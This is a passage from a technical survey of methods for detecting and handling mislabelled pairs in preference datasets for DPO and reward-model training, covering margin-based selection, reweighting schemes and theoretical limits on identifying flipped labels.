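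| Pair | Explicit margin | Implicit margin | Signed difference | Difference of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear win, already learned | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Close call | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Clear win, not yet learned | 6.0 | 0.2 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Reward model's mistake | 6.2 | −5.5 | 11.7 | 0.7 |

The signed formula gives the mistaken pair a score of 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, so a trainer who kept the highest-scoring pairs would almost certainly keep it. Huang and colleagues therefore take the absolute value of each margin before subtracting. The pair then scores 0.7, below the average of about 1.3.

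This removes the pair without settling which model is right. The margins could also have been 6.2 and −5.5 if the label had been correct and the language model had strongly preferred a false answer. That pair would be among the most useful in the dataset, but it would also score 0.7. Using absolute values also doesn't help when the reward model is wrong and the language model has no firm preference. Margins of 6.2 and 0.2 give a score of 6.0, so the trainer would probably keep the mislabelled pair.

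To check the formula, Huang and colleagues selected the top 10% of pairs with each version and had GPT-4 judge them again. GPT-4's judgments matched the reward model's labels notably more often on the pairs selected with absolute values. This suggests that wrong labels are more common where the two models strongly disagree. But the check didn't include pairs selected by explicit margin alone, so it doesn't show that the implicit margin adds any protection of its own. It also doesn't show how many correct labels the absolute values removed.

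The implicit margin also presents a practical difficulty. It is zero for every pair at the start of DPO, so Huang and colleagues use the margin from SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. SimPO's reward is β times the average log-probability per token of a response. Before preference training, this reflects how typical the text is of the model's output, which is a weak guide to which answer is correct. The ranking also depends on β. When β is very small, pairs with large explicit margins have the highest alignment potential, and when it is very large, pairs with small implicit margins do. The researchers list the need to tune β as a limitation.

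In the main selection test, Llama-3 8B and Gemma-2 9B were trained on the top 40% of two datasets, about 24,000 pairs each. Selecting pairs by alignment potential rather than at random raised the models' length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 scores by 2.5 and 6.2 points, and their Arena-Hard scores by 4.7 and 7.1 points. Selecting large explicit margins or small implicit ones also beat random selection. A reward model had labelled both datasets, so selecting small margins could not pick up annotators' slips.

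A second set of tests gave less clear results. The researchers started with 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and added 10,000 pairs built from prompts that the language model had rewritten. With DPO, the Llama model scored 35.4 on Arena-Hard when the new pairs were selected by alignment potential and 31.4 when they were selected by explicit margin. It scored 35.0 when the researchers instead added 10,000 more ordinary UltraFeedback prompts without selection. With SimPO, the three scores were 34.6, 32.6 and 28.5, in the same order, so the benefit of selection depended heavily on the loss.

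Huang and colleagues also prove that training on the pairs with the largest remaining gap takes less than half as many steps as training on random pairs. But the proof assumes the trainer knows the true rewards. It also uses the full distance between the margins (11.7 for the mistaken pair), so it doesn't cover the version with absolute values that they use in practice.

### Combining margins from different models

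Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, favour large margins of both kinds. This seems to contradict the advice to select small implicit margins, but they compute their implicit margins differently. They train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 random pairs and then use it to score the whole dataset, so nearly every margin is held out, meaning that the model never trained on that pair. A large held-out margin means that training on 2,000 other pairs moved the model towards the response that the label prefers. If the model had trained on the pair itself, a large margin could mean only that it had memorised the label.

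Their theoretical argument is that random label errors shrink the best-fitting rewards towards zero, because they make the labels harder to predict. If every label were a coin flip, the best fit would give all responses the same reward. Selecting large-margin pairs pushes the rewards away from zero, because the selected pairs look more clear-cut than the population they came from. The two effects needn't cancel. Deng and colleagues note that the rewards can grow without limit if the model can separate all the selected pairs, so training needs regularisation or early stopping. A trainer therefore shouldn't read margins as probabilities after this kind of selection.

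To combine margins, they convert each one to a number between 0 and 1:

p = (m − L) / (U − L)

Here m is the margin, L is a lower limit of −2, and U is an upper limit near the largest margins in the dataset. Anything outside the limits moves to the nearest one. The combined score for two margins is

P = p₁p₂ / [p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)]

If U is 8, a margin of 6 becomes 0.8 and a margin of 0 becomes 0.2. Two margins of 6 give a combined score of 0.94, while a 6 and a 0 give only 0.5. A single margin of −2 or lower sets the score to 0 unless the other margin has reached the upper limit. Under Bradley–Terry, a margin of 0 is neutral and should become 0.5, not 0.2, so P is useful for ranking pairs but isn't a real probability that the label is correct.

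The formula also assumes that the implicit and explicit margins are independent sources of evidence. Across their datasets, Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two, and pairs with high implicit margins had a wide range of explicit margins, including strongly negative ones. The weak correlation could mean that the two margins capture different aspects of quality, or that one of them is mostly noise.

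Implicit margins from the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter Llama models, by contrast, were strongly correlated. The smaller model can therefore select data for the larger one, which saves compute, but using both models' margins adds little independent evidence. The two models belong to the same family and learned from the same kind of labels, so they may well make the same mistakes. Multiplying their margins together in the formula would count much of the same evidence twice.

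To compare the ends of each margin's range, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 2,000 pairs at a time. The explicit margins came from Skywork, a strong public reward model. The table gives each trained model's win rate against reference answers, as judged by GPT-4.

| Pairs used for training | Reddit summaries | Anthropic dialogues | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
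| Largest explicit margins | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Explicit margins near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| Most negative explicit margins | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| Largest implicit margins | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Implicit margins near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Most negative implicit margins | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| Highest combined scores | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| Full dataset | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

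Pairs with margins near zero were somewhat worse than random ones in every column. Pairs with strongly negative margins were usually far worse, so contradicted labels seem to cause most of the harm in these datasets, and close calls much less. Neither the implicit nor the explicit margin was reliable alone. Selecting the largest implicit margins worked well on two datasets but did worse than random selection on the Reddit summaries. On Anthropic's dialogues, even the pairs with the most negative explicit margins produced a fairly good model, which suggests that Skywork often contradicted correct labels there.

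The training curves also show that a contradicted label isn't necessarily hard to learn. Training loss fell as fast on pairs with the most negative margins as on those with the most positive, and stayed high only on pairs with margins near zero. A model trained only on contradicted labels learns a consistent but wrong preference, so low loss on those pairs doesn't show that their labels are correct. This matters for methods such as Selective DPO, which drop the pairs a model finds difficult.

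In larger tests, the team selected 6,000 pairs, about 10% of the data, and trained 8-billion-parameter Llama models. On length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0, the combined score beat the full dataset by 1.4 to 4.1 points, but beat the better of the two single margins by only 0.2 to 1.3 points. The better single margin was the implicit one in two settings and the explicit one in the other two, so the main benefit of combining them is that the trainer doesn't have to guess which to use.

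Training on large-margin subsets with a low β can also degrade a model. When Deng and colleagues set β to 0.01, a tenth of the usual value, their models sometimes produced repeated or chaotic text, and AlpacaEval win rates fell by more than 10 points. The probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses had dropped sharply.

### Preference variance as an alternative to the gap

A reward gap depends on only two scores, so one very bad response can make a prompt look informative. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, instead sample five responses to a prompt, score them with a reward model, and convert the score difference for each pair into a Bradley–Terry probability p. Preference variance is the average of (p − 0.5)² over all pairs. It ranges from 0, when all responses score the same, to 0.25.

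Suppose the five responses to one prompt score 10, 10, 10, 10 and 0, and those to another score 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0. The first prompt has a larger reward gap (10 versus 8) but a smaller preference variance (0.10 versus 0.20), because six of its ten pairs are ties. The logistic function also limits the effect of extreme scores, since it maps gaps of 8 and 10 to almost the same value.

Guo and colleagues prove that a prompt with low preference variance can produce only a small DPO gradient. The proof doesn't guarantee a large or useful gradient when the variance is high. In the version that covers selection with a separate reward model, the upper bound on the gradient also includes an error term of at least twice the largest disagreement between the explicit and implicit rewards. A disagreement of 0.13 on one response is enough to make this term larger than any possible preference variance, so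 the experiments support the method better than the theorem does.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on either the half of the prompts with the highest preference variance or the half with the largest reward gap. They did this with reward models of three sizes. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with length-corrected rates in brackets.

| Dataset and size of reward model | Highest preference variance | Largest reward gap | Lowest preference variance |
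|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogues, 8B | 40.9 (35.1) | 38.9 (34.7) | 38.0 (35.0) |
| Anthropic dialogues, 3B | 41.1 (35.8) | 39.1 (33.7) | 39.0 (34.9) |
| Anthropic dialogues, 1B | 39.9 (36.4) | 38.9 (35.3) | 38.2 (33.8) |
| WebGPT, 8B | 40.9 (35.4) | 39.5 (34.9) | 37.8 (33.7) |
| WebGPT, 3B | 40.6 (36.3) | 38.9 (34.6) | 38.2 (33.6) |
| WebGPT, 1B | 40.1 (35.2) | 38.6 (34.3) | 38.1 (34.1) |

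Selecting by preference variance beats selecting by reward gap in all twelve comparisons, but by no more than 2.1 points, and a single win rate on this benchmark has a standard error of about 1.5. The raw win rates don't support Guo and colleagues' claim that the advantage widens significantly with the least reliable reward model. When the 1B reward model replaces the 8B one, the lead falls from 2.0 to 1.0 points on the Anthropic data and barely changes on WebGPT, a set of questions and answers based on web sources. The length-corrected lead does grow, but it is largest with the 3B model. The weak reward models selected data about as well as the strong one did, so either the method tolerates errors in the scores or the choice of prompts matters little here.

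In a separate experiment on the original UltraFeedback pairs, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest preference variance gave a win rate of 37.0%, compared with a best of 36.5% for the full dataset. This is good evidence that the dataset is redundant. Guo and colleagues describe the labels as human, but UltraFeedback's ratings came from GPT-4, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when human labels contain errors.

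### Adjusting a pair's influence instead of dropping it

Two of the soft methods treat a small margin as a sign that the label may be unreliable: γ-PO (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*) and the Act-Adaptive Margin (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *ChARM*). Two others treat it as a sign that the model needs to learn more: MADPO (Rho, 2025, *Margin Adaptive DPO*) and the method in *APLOT* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025).

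**γ-PO** gives each pair its own target margin. It lowers the target where the current implicit margin is small and raises it where the margin is large, with a penalty that keeps the targets from spreading too far apart. The assumption is that small-margin labels are ambiguous and may be noise. If the usual target of 1 becomes 0.5 for small or negative margins and 1.5 for large ones, the gradient weight falls from 0.73 to 0.62 at a margin of 0 and rises from 0.12 to 0.18 at a margin of 3. At a margin of −3, the weight falls only from 0.98 to 0.97, so changes of this size barely reduce the influence of a flipped label when the model strongly favours the other response.

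Sun and colleagues tested the method by flipping 10% or 20% of the labels at random and training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with SimPO. They compared it with a method that assumes a fixed flip rate for all pairs and with β-DPO, which adjusts β for each batch and samples pairs near a chosen margin more often. The scores below are averages over AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard.

| Method, applied to SimPO | No added flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | Total drop |
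|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9 | 24.9 | 23.1 | 3.8 |
| Fixed flip rate | 27.1 | 25.9 | 24.1 | 3.0 |
| β-DPO's adjustments | 27.7 | 25.5 | 24.4 | 3.3 |
| γ-PO | 29.0 | 26.3 | 24.7 | 4.3 |

γ-PO seems to improve training generally without making it more resistant to flipped labels. It has the highest score in every column, and Sun and colleagues conclude that it handles flipped data better. But it led the next-best method by only 0.4 and 0.3 points on the flipped data, and flipping labels lowered its score more than that of any other method, including plain SimPO.

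They also argue that γ-PO is equivalent to using softer labels for ambiguous pairs. Their derivation requires the change in target to be much smaller than the margin, which rules out pairs with margins near zero. For a positive margin with a lowered target, the formula gives negative smoothing, the opposite of what they describe.

The **Act-Adaptive Margin** is for reward models that judge how well a chatbot plays a character. The reward model can still generate text, and the target margin is the log-probability it gives the chosen response minus the log-probability it gives the rejected one. The target is therefore large when the model's probabilities strongly favour the chosen response, and negative when they favour the rejected one. At a reward margin of 0, a target of −3 reduces the gradient weight from 0.50 to 0.05, so a pair whose label conflicts with these probabilities can lose most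 of its influence on training. But the formula adds up log-probabilities over all the words, and longer responses usually have lower totals. A long rejected response can therefore raise the target even if each of its words is likely.

Fang and colleagues also use this quantity in a three-way version of rating-gap filtering. They add it to the reward gap, accept unlabelled pairs with a high total as training data, and set aside pairs with a middling total for later rounds. For pairs with a low total, they have a language model rewrite the rejected response to make it worse, for example by removing the character's gestures and tone. This makes the label more reliable, but it replaces a subtle comparison with an easy one. They report that the whole system improves on an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model by 13%, but this figure doesn't isolate the effect of the margin.

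**MADPO** first trains a reward model on the preference pairs and then multiplies each pair's DPO loss by

w = σ(cΔ) / σ(Δ)

where Δ is the explicit margin. The factor c is above 1 for margins smaller than a threshold τ and below 1 for larger ones. If Δ is −τ or lower, w is simply 1, because the formula would otherwise give enormous weights. With τ at 7, and c at 3 for small margins and 0.5 for large ones, the weights are:

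| Explicit margin | +8 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w | 0.98 | 1.30 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 1.00 |

The table shows that MADPO amplifies the *reward model's* preference on hard pairs, whereas Rho describes it as amplifying the signal from those pairs. A label gains weight if the reward model slightly agrees with it and loses most of its weight if the reward model slightly disagrees. MADPO therefore relies on the reward model picking the right winner on close pairs and only understating the difference. A label that the reward model strongly contradicts is more likely to be flipped, yet it returns to full weight. The reward model has also trained on the same pairs, so a flipped label that it has memorised would have a positive margin and might even gain weight.

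Rho tested MADPO on Reddit summaries with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its win rate exceeded its loss rate by 31 to 35 points against plain DPO and by 2 to 11 points against β-DPO. Almost all the benefit came from the change to small-margin pairs. With that change alone, the model led the untrained Qwen model by 80 to 83 points, compared with 42 to 45 for plain DPO. Small-margin pairs may be especially informative, but the same change also reduces the influence of labels that the reward model mildly disagrees with, and the experiments don't separate the two effects.

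Rho also flipped the labels on 30% of the pairs, choosing pairs with large positive margins. Gradients stayed stable with the limit on negative margins and spiked without it. The test measured only gradient size, not the quality of the resulting model. At a weight of 1, MADPO learns from these wrong labels just as plain DPO does.

**APLOT** changes the training of the reward model itself, setting a larger target margin when the responses are similar in meaning and the model predicts only a small difference in reward. It calculates the targets across a whole batch with optimal transport, a method for finding the best overall match between two sets of items. APLOT assumes that the label is correct and the model hasn't yet learned the distinction. If the label is flipped, the reward model's negative margin also tends to raise the target, so the loss pushes the model harder in the wrong direction.

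Li and colleagues nevertheless report good results with noisy labels. After they added 20% label noise to 20,000 training pairs, APLOT averaged 76.2% accuracy on three tests, compared with 72.4% for the plain loss and 75.2% for the best alternative. Most of its lead over the plain loss came from one test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, where it scored 81.8% against 72.9%. They didn't report this comparison without the added noise, so APLOT may be a better loss in general, as γ-PO seems to be.

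### Which choice suits which noise

Favouring large explicit margins makes sense when labelling errors fall mostly on close calls, such as those caused by hesitation or fatigue. It removes many doubtful labels, and the pairs lost would have added little to training. It does more harm when the reward model assigns a small margin to an important difference, such as that between a correct program and a copy with one fatal bug. If automated tests supplied the label, it is probably right, and the small margin reflects a weakness in the reward model. Raising the target, as APLOT does, makes more sense in that case. MADPO would be riskier, because it relies on the reward model for the pairs that the model can't score reliably.

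Swapped columns and badly merged files need a different remedy because they flip the labels of easy and hard pairs alike. Filtering by absolute margin leaves the flip rate unchanged, and changing the weight of close pairs hardly affects it. The sign of a held-out margin is more useful. Training on pairs with strongly negative margins gives poor results, which suggests that dropping them is often worthwhile. Reversing their labels needs stronger evidence than dropping them does.

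Selecting pairs with small implicit margins works best when the labels are already reliable and the aim is to save computation. If some labels are randomly flipped, this method becomes riskier as training goes on. The model learns the general pattern, so margins rise on correct pairs but stay low or negative on flipped ones. Repeatedly selecting the lowest signed margins would therefore yield a growing share of flipped pairs. Selecting the smallest absolute margins avoids the most negative pairs, but it still keeps flipped pairs whose margins are crossing from negative to positive as the model memorises them.

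When a reward model supplied the labels, its margins can't be used to find labelling mistakes, because they always favour the response the model labelled as better. To find those mistakes, the trainer needs a second model trained on different data, and a smaller model from the same family is a poor substitute.

None of these methods suits disputed pairs. Favouring large positive margins, for example, drops honest minority labels along with the mistakes.

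## How much one label and one margin can reveal

When a margin contradicts a label, either the label or the model could be wrong. Suppose the trainer didn't need a model because it knew the true difference in reward between the two responses in every pair. No real method can do better than this, but even then the trainer often couldn't tell from a single label whether someone had flipped it.

### What a perfectly known margin adds

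We assume each label arises in two steps. First, an annotator forms a preference, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model. Then, with probability ε (the flip rate), the opposite preference is recorded by accident. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) makes the same distinction for classification in general. In that paper, clean labels may already be uncertain, and "corruption" means only the extra uncertainty that comes from outside.

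Let ξ be the true margin, meaning the reward margin computed from the true rewards. The recorded label could have come about in two ways. Either the annotator preferred the chosen response and nothing went wrong, which has probability (1 − ε)σ(ξ), or the annotator preferred the rejected one and an accident reversed the label, which has probability εσ(−ξ). The chance of a flip is the second probability as a share of the total:

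P(flip) = εσ(−ξ) / [(1 − ε)σ(ξ) + εσ(−ξ)]

Since σ(−ξ)/σ(ξ) equals e^−ξ, the formula is simpler as odds:

odds of a flip = [ε / (1 − ε)] · e^−ξ

Each extra point of contradiction multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The starting point is the flip rate, so the same margin can mean very different things in two datasets:

| True margin ξ | Chance of a flip, ε = 1% | ε = 5% | ε = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
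| +3 | 0.05% | 0.3% | 1% |
| +1 | 0.4% | 2% | 8% |
| 0 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| −1 | 3% | 13% | 40% |
| −3 | 17% | 51% | 83% |
| −5 | 60% | 89% | 97% |

At a margin of 0, the chance that a label was flipped is just the flip rate, ε. A flip is more likely than not only when the margin is below −log((1 − ε)/ε), which is −1.4 for a flip rate of 20%, −2.9 for 5% and −4.6 for 1%. Zero is therefore a poor cutoff for reversing labels. A trainer who doesn't know the flip rate can't convert a margin into the probability of a flip.

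The next table shows what would happen to 1,000 pairs with a true gap of 1 and 1,000 pairs with a true gap of 3, at a flip rate of 20%.

| | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels with a negative margin | 146 | 191 |
| Correctly recorded labels with a negative margin | 215 | 38 |
| Flipped labels with a positive margin | 54 | 9 |
| Correctly recorded labels with a positive margin | 585 | 762 |

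If the trainer flags every negative margin, the detection rate is 95% at a gap of 3, and 83% of the flags are right. At a gap of 1, the detection rate is 73% and only 40% of the flags are right. When a flipped label has a positive margin, the annotator preferred the worse response and the flip accidentally recorded the better one. A trainer can't find these flips from the margin, but has little reason to look for them.

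The 215 correctly recorded labels matter more. They are 27% of the 800 labels that were not accidentally flipped, and the share would be the same if the flip rate were zero. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry model without adding any flips, and 33.6% of them differed from a noiseless judge's labels. The figure would be the same if every pair had a gap of about 0.7. Someone who compared those labels with the true rewards might report that a third of the data was wrong, although every label recorded the simulated annotator's preference.

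### The least possible error

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a limit that applies to any method with one label per pair. Let d be the true gap between the two responses, taken in an order that doesn't depend on the label. If a flip is as likely as not beforehand, the lowest possible chance of misjudging whether the label is a flip is

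1 / (1 + e^|d|)

The best rule is to call a label a flip whenever it favours the response with the lower reward. The rule fails exactly when the annotator's own preference went against the rewards. Under Bradley–Terry, this happens with probability σ(−|d|), where d is the reward gap. That probability is 50% at a gap of 0, 27% at 1, 4.7% at 3 and 0.7% at 5.

Few datasets have half their labels flipped. At a lower flip rate ε, the trainer can also flag nothing, which is wrong only for the flipped labels. The lowest possible error is then the smaller of ε and 1/(1 + e^|d|). At a flip rate of 20%, flagging nothing is the most accurate policy for pairs with a gap |d| below 1.4, but it misses every flip among them.

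Luo and colleagues also ask when a trainer could find every flip among n pairs without a mistake. The gaps would have to be slightly larger than log n. The chance of misjudging a pair with gap d is at most e^−|d|, which is 1/n at a gap of log n, so n such pairs produce about one mistake. If every gap exceeds log n by a fixed percentage, the expected number of mistakes shrinks towards zero as n grows. For 100,000 pairs, log n is about 11.5. The chance of a perfect result is about 37% if every gap is exactly 11.5, and about 90% if every gap is 20% larger.

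Conversely, if a fixed share of the pairs have gaps below some constant, the chance of judging every pair correctly falls to zero as n grows, because each of those pairs is a separate opportunity for error. Luo and colleagues prove this for a flip rate of one half, but the reasoning carries over to lower rates. At a flip rate of 20%, a trainer has at most a 0.8 chance of judging a pair with a gap of 1 correctly, so the chance of judging a hundred such pairs correctly is at most about two in ten billion. At a gap of 11.5, only one judgment in 100,000 would favour the less preferred response. Real datasets contain many pairs with smaller gaps, and collecting more data doesn't make those pairs any clearer.

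Besides known gaps, the limit depends on several assumptions, including that the labels are independent of one another given the gaps and the flips. InstructGPT's labels break this assumption because they came from rankings, so several mild contradictions involving the same response might together expose a mistake that none would expose alone.

The Bradley–Terry model must also hold at extreme reward gaps, which is doubtful for people. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on people's comparisons of short video clips. They assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because human error "doesn't decay to 0" as the gap grows. Random answers are right half the time, so this is a 5% flip rate. If they were right, nearly all contradictory labels on very clear pairs are slips, which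 are the flips that margins can find.

A filter can therefore be useful even though perfect recovery is impossible. If the gaps were known to be at least 3.5, flagging the labels that contradict them would catch at least 97% of the flips on those pairs and flag at most 3% of the correct labels. In simulations with flips of this kind, Luo and colleagues' method caught 95% of them, but it caught only about 30% of random flips when the margins came from a real language model.

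No such filter can catch flips on close calls, but each of these flips does little damage. When two email summaries are equally good, the label is already random, and an accidental reversal leaves it random. More generally, a flip lowers the chance that the label favours the better response from σ(|d|) to σ(−|d|), a drop of 0.91 at a gap of 3 and 0.46 at a gap of 1. The same drop determines how well a trainer can detect the flip, so the flips that are hardest to find distort the labels least. This fits the selection experiments of Deng and colleagues, in which pairs with margins near zero did far less harm than pairs with strongly negative ones.

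Many such flips can still distort the size of the rewards. Annotators label a clear pair almost the same way whether its reward gap is 5 or 10, so the size of the gaps must be estimated mainly from closer pairs. Flips in those pairs make annotators seem less decisive than they are. Luo and colleagues explain that this biases every estimate of the rewards' scale, even when the responses are ranked correctly.

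### Why estimated margins do worse

A real trainer has to estimate the gaps, usually from the same labels that contain the flips. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, derive what DPO learns in that situation. If q is the probability that the recorded label favours the better response, the best-fitting margin is log(q/(1 − q)). Flips pull q towards one half, so they shrink the margin:

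| True gap | q at a 20% flip rate | Best-fitting margin | True chance that a contradicting label is a flip | Chance calculated from the fitted margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 40% | 31% |
| 3 | 0.77 | 1.22 | 83% | 46% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.36 | 97% | 49% |
| 10 | 0.80 | 1.39 | over 99.9% | 50% |

The fitted margin can't exceed log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, however large the true gap is. A trainer who put fitted margins into the flip formula would therefore never conclude that a label was more likely than not to be flipped, even if it marked Sydney as the better answer for the capital of Australia.

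If the flip rate ε is known and the same for every pair, the trainer can undo the shrinkage with σ(d) = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). But the recovered gap d is very sensitive to small errors in q when q is near its ceiling of 1 − ε. At a flip rate of 20%, an estimate of 0.79 for q gives a gap of 4.1, while an estimate of 0.80 gives an infinite one.

The ceiling applies only when a model learns the general pattern across many similar pairs instead of memorising individual labels. Measuring a pair's margin with a model that wasn't trained on that pair avoids memorisation, but the margin still shrinks because the training data also contains flipped labels.

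The flip formula also needs margins in units of log-odds, where a margin of 3 means odds of 20 to 1. If a model's margins are twice as large as they should be, a reported −3 is really −1.5, and at a flip rate of 20% the chance of a flip is 53%, not 83%. Luo and colleagues note that margins grow as training sharpens a language model, so a fixed cutoff flags more and more pairs. They divide each margin by a robust measure of the margins' spread across the dataset. This steadies the cutoff, but a standardised margin of −3 no longer corresponds to any particular odds. Standardised margins help rank labels by how suspicious they are, but they don't give the probability that any label is wrong.

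*ResponseRank* (2025) notes that a model trained on comparisons can meaningfully compare only items connected by similar training comparisons. If the training pairs never compare one kind of response with another, the model's margin between those two kinds has little basis in the data.

### A small gap or an unreliable label

Knowing q exactly would still not settle why annotators disagree. Luo and colleagues give each label a reliability w, the chance that it records the true preference and not its opposite, and show that the probability of the observed label is

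½ + (w − ½) · tanh(ξ/2)

The hyperbolic tangent term runs from −1 to 1 and measures how strongly the true margin supports the label. The reliability and the margin enter only as a product, so a small value of one looks the same as a small value of the other. Suppose labels on a pair would favour response A 60% of the time, which a single label can't reveal. The pair could have a true margin of 0.4 and perfectly reliable labels, or a true margin of 3 and a flip rate of 39%.

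Economists face the same problem in logit models of choice, which have the same form as Bradley–Terry. In *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, Hess and Rose explain that the data identify only the product of people's preferences and a scale factor that falls as their choices become noisier. A careless person with strong preferences can therefore look like a careful person with weak ones. Hess and Rose argue that models which seem to separate random differences in noise from random differences in taste only fit more flexible distributions. They accept that the two can be separated with extra measurements that bear on the noise.

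Without any assumption about noise, choices don't even show which option is better. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, explain that a person can pick one option more than half the time and still value the other more on average, if the noise is lopsided. The same can happen across a population. If A is better by 1 point for 80% of users and worse by 5 points for the rest, A would win about 59% of the labels, although B's average reward is 0.2 points higher.

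Repeated labels can help. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, show that one comparison per user and task reveals only an average win rate, whereas several reveal information about each user's own probabilities. To rank systems by average utility, the number of repeats needs to grow only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility. But they assume that the scale of the noise is known, and a trainer with suspect labels doesn't know it. Repeats are also scarce. An early dataset they cite from LM Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, has 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

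Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, prove that noisy labels with two classes are identifiable only with at least three labels per item, and *InstanT* (2023) reaches the same minimum. The minimum comes from counting unknowns, which for preference pairs would be the share of pairs in which the first response is truly better, the error rate on those pairs, and the error rate on the others. With three labels, the first response can get 0, 1, 2 or 3 votes, and the frequencies of these outcomes give three independent numbers.

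That argument assumes that every pair has a right answer and none is a close call. InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement rate could mean that about 16% of labels are mistakes, or that labelers choose at random on about 55% of pairs. With three labels per pair, all three would agree on about 59% of pairs in either case, because with two options the pairwise agreement rate determines how often three labels all match. Four labels would distinguish the cases, since they would split evenly on about 11% of pairs in the first and 21% in the second. But no number of anonymous labels can show whether the 16% are mistakes or the minority view in a population whose tastes split 84 to 16 on every pair.

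Instead of collecting more labels, a trainer can make an assumption about the noise, most often that every pair has the same flip rate, ε. Agreement on the clearest pairs then can't exceed 1 − ε, so the highest agreement observed gives an estimate of ε. *Classification with unknown class-conditional label noise on non-compact feature spaces* (2019) applies this idea by estimating the highest probability that each class reaches in the noisy data. The method needs some pairs on which people would nearly all agree. If the clearest pair has only 95% true support and the flip rate is 20%, agreement peaks at 77%, and the trainer would infer a flip rate of 23%. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) also assumes a single rate of random answers but fits it to the data, and notes that Christiano and colleagues didn't explain their choice of 10%.

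*Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Noise Using Local Maximum Likelihood* (2023) studies items whose true probability is known to be one half, which for preference pairs means known ties. If all labels are equally likely to flip, the labels on tied pairs stay at 50–50 whatever the flip rate, so they can't be used to estimate it. They can show that flips are more common in one direction. If 10% of preferences for the first response and 20% of preferences for the second are reversed, the first response will win 55% of the labels on tied pairs.

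A trainer who knows which annotator labelled each pair can instead assume that each annotator's reliability is constant. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes models that multiply the score gap by the annotator's reliability, which they learn from many comparisons. These models can show that one annotator is noisier than another, but doubling every reliability and halving every score would leave the predictions unchanged. If reliability can vary freely from pair to pair, the problem has no unique solution, as *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (2022) points out for label noise in general.

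Even if every label is equally likely to be flipped, a 20% flip rate with one set of rewards fits the data exactly as well as an 80% flip rate with the opposite rewards. Trainers rule out the second explanation by assuming that most labels are right. That is usually safe, but it would fail for a file of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons whose labels someone forgot to reverse.

Response times provide evidence without such assumptions about noise. People generally decide faster when one option is clearly better, so minority choices should be quick if they come from strong preferences. Suppose people choose A 60% of the time. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that A must be at least as good as B if, at every moment, the fraction of all B choices made by then is no more than 1.5 times the fraction of all A choices made by then. The test requires response times from many choices between the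 same two options, because a single quick answer could reflect a strong preference or a careless click.

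## Treating negative margins as a sign of wrong labels

Few preference datasets record response times or collect repeated labels, so a trainer looking for wrong labels usually has to rely on a fitted margin. The simplest rule is to suspect any label with a negative margin. Two well-known methods rank pairs in nearly the same way but treat the lowest-ranked pairs differently. One reverses their labels because its designers think they are wrong, while the other drops the pairs because its designers think most of the labels are right but too hard for the model to learn.

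### Ten reward models and a sorted list

Wang and colleagues developed the reversing method in early 2024. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, giving each model the same pairs in a different random order. They averaged the ten margins for each pair and sorted the pairs from lowest to highest average. About a quarter of the averages were negative, compared with about 15% on OpenAI's summarisation data, as Wang, Zheng and colleagues reported in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (2024), a later conference version of the work.

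Averaging across the ten models removes the chance effects of training order but not the mistakes that all ten make. They are likely to share many mistakes because they start from the same 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and were trained on the same labels.

The three example pairs mentioned earlier show how closely the ten models agree:

| Prompt | Average margin | Standard deviation | Average divided by standard deviation |
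|---|---|---|---|
| How to study for a test | −5.86 | 0.75 | −7.8 |
| Outdoor running routine | 0.0027 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| A singer's home address | 9.16 | 0.99 | 9.3 |

The standard deviation is larger at both ends of the list than in the middle. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have difficulty agreeing on serious errors and strong preferences, but a difference in reward scale would produce the same pattern. If one model's rewards are all 10% larger than another's, their margins differ by about 0.6 when the average margin is −6 and by nothing when it is 0. The last column is more informative because it shows that the models almost certainly agree on the winner at both ends of the list and disagree in the middle.

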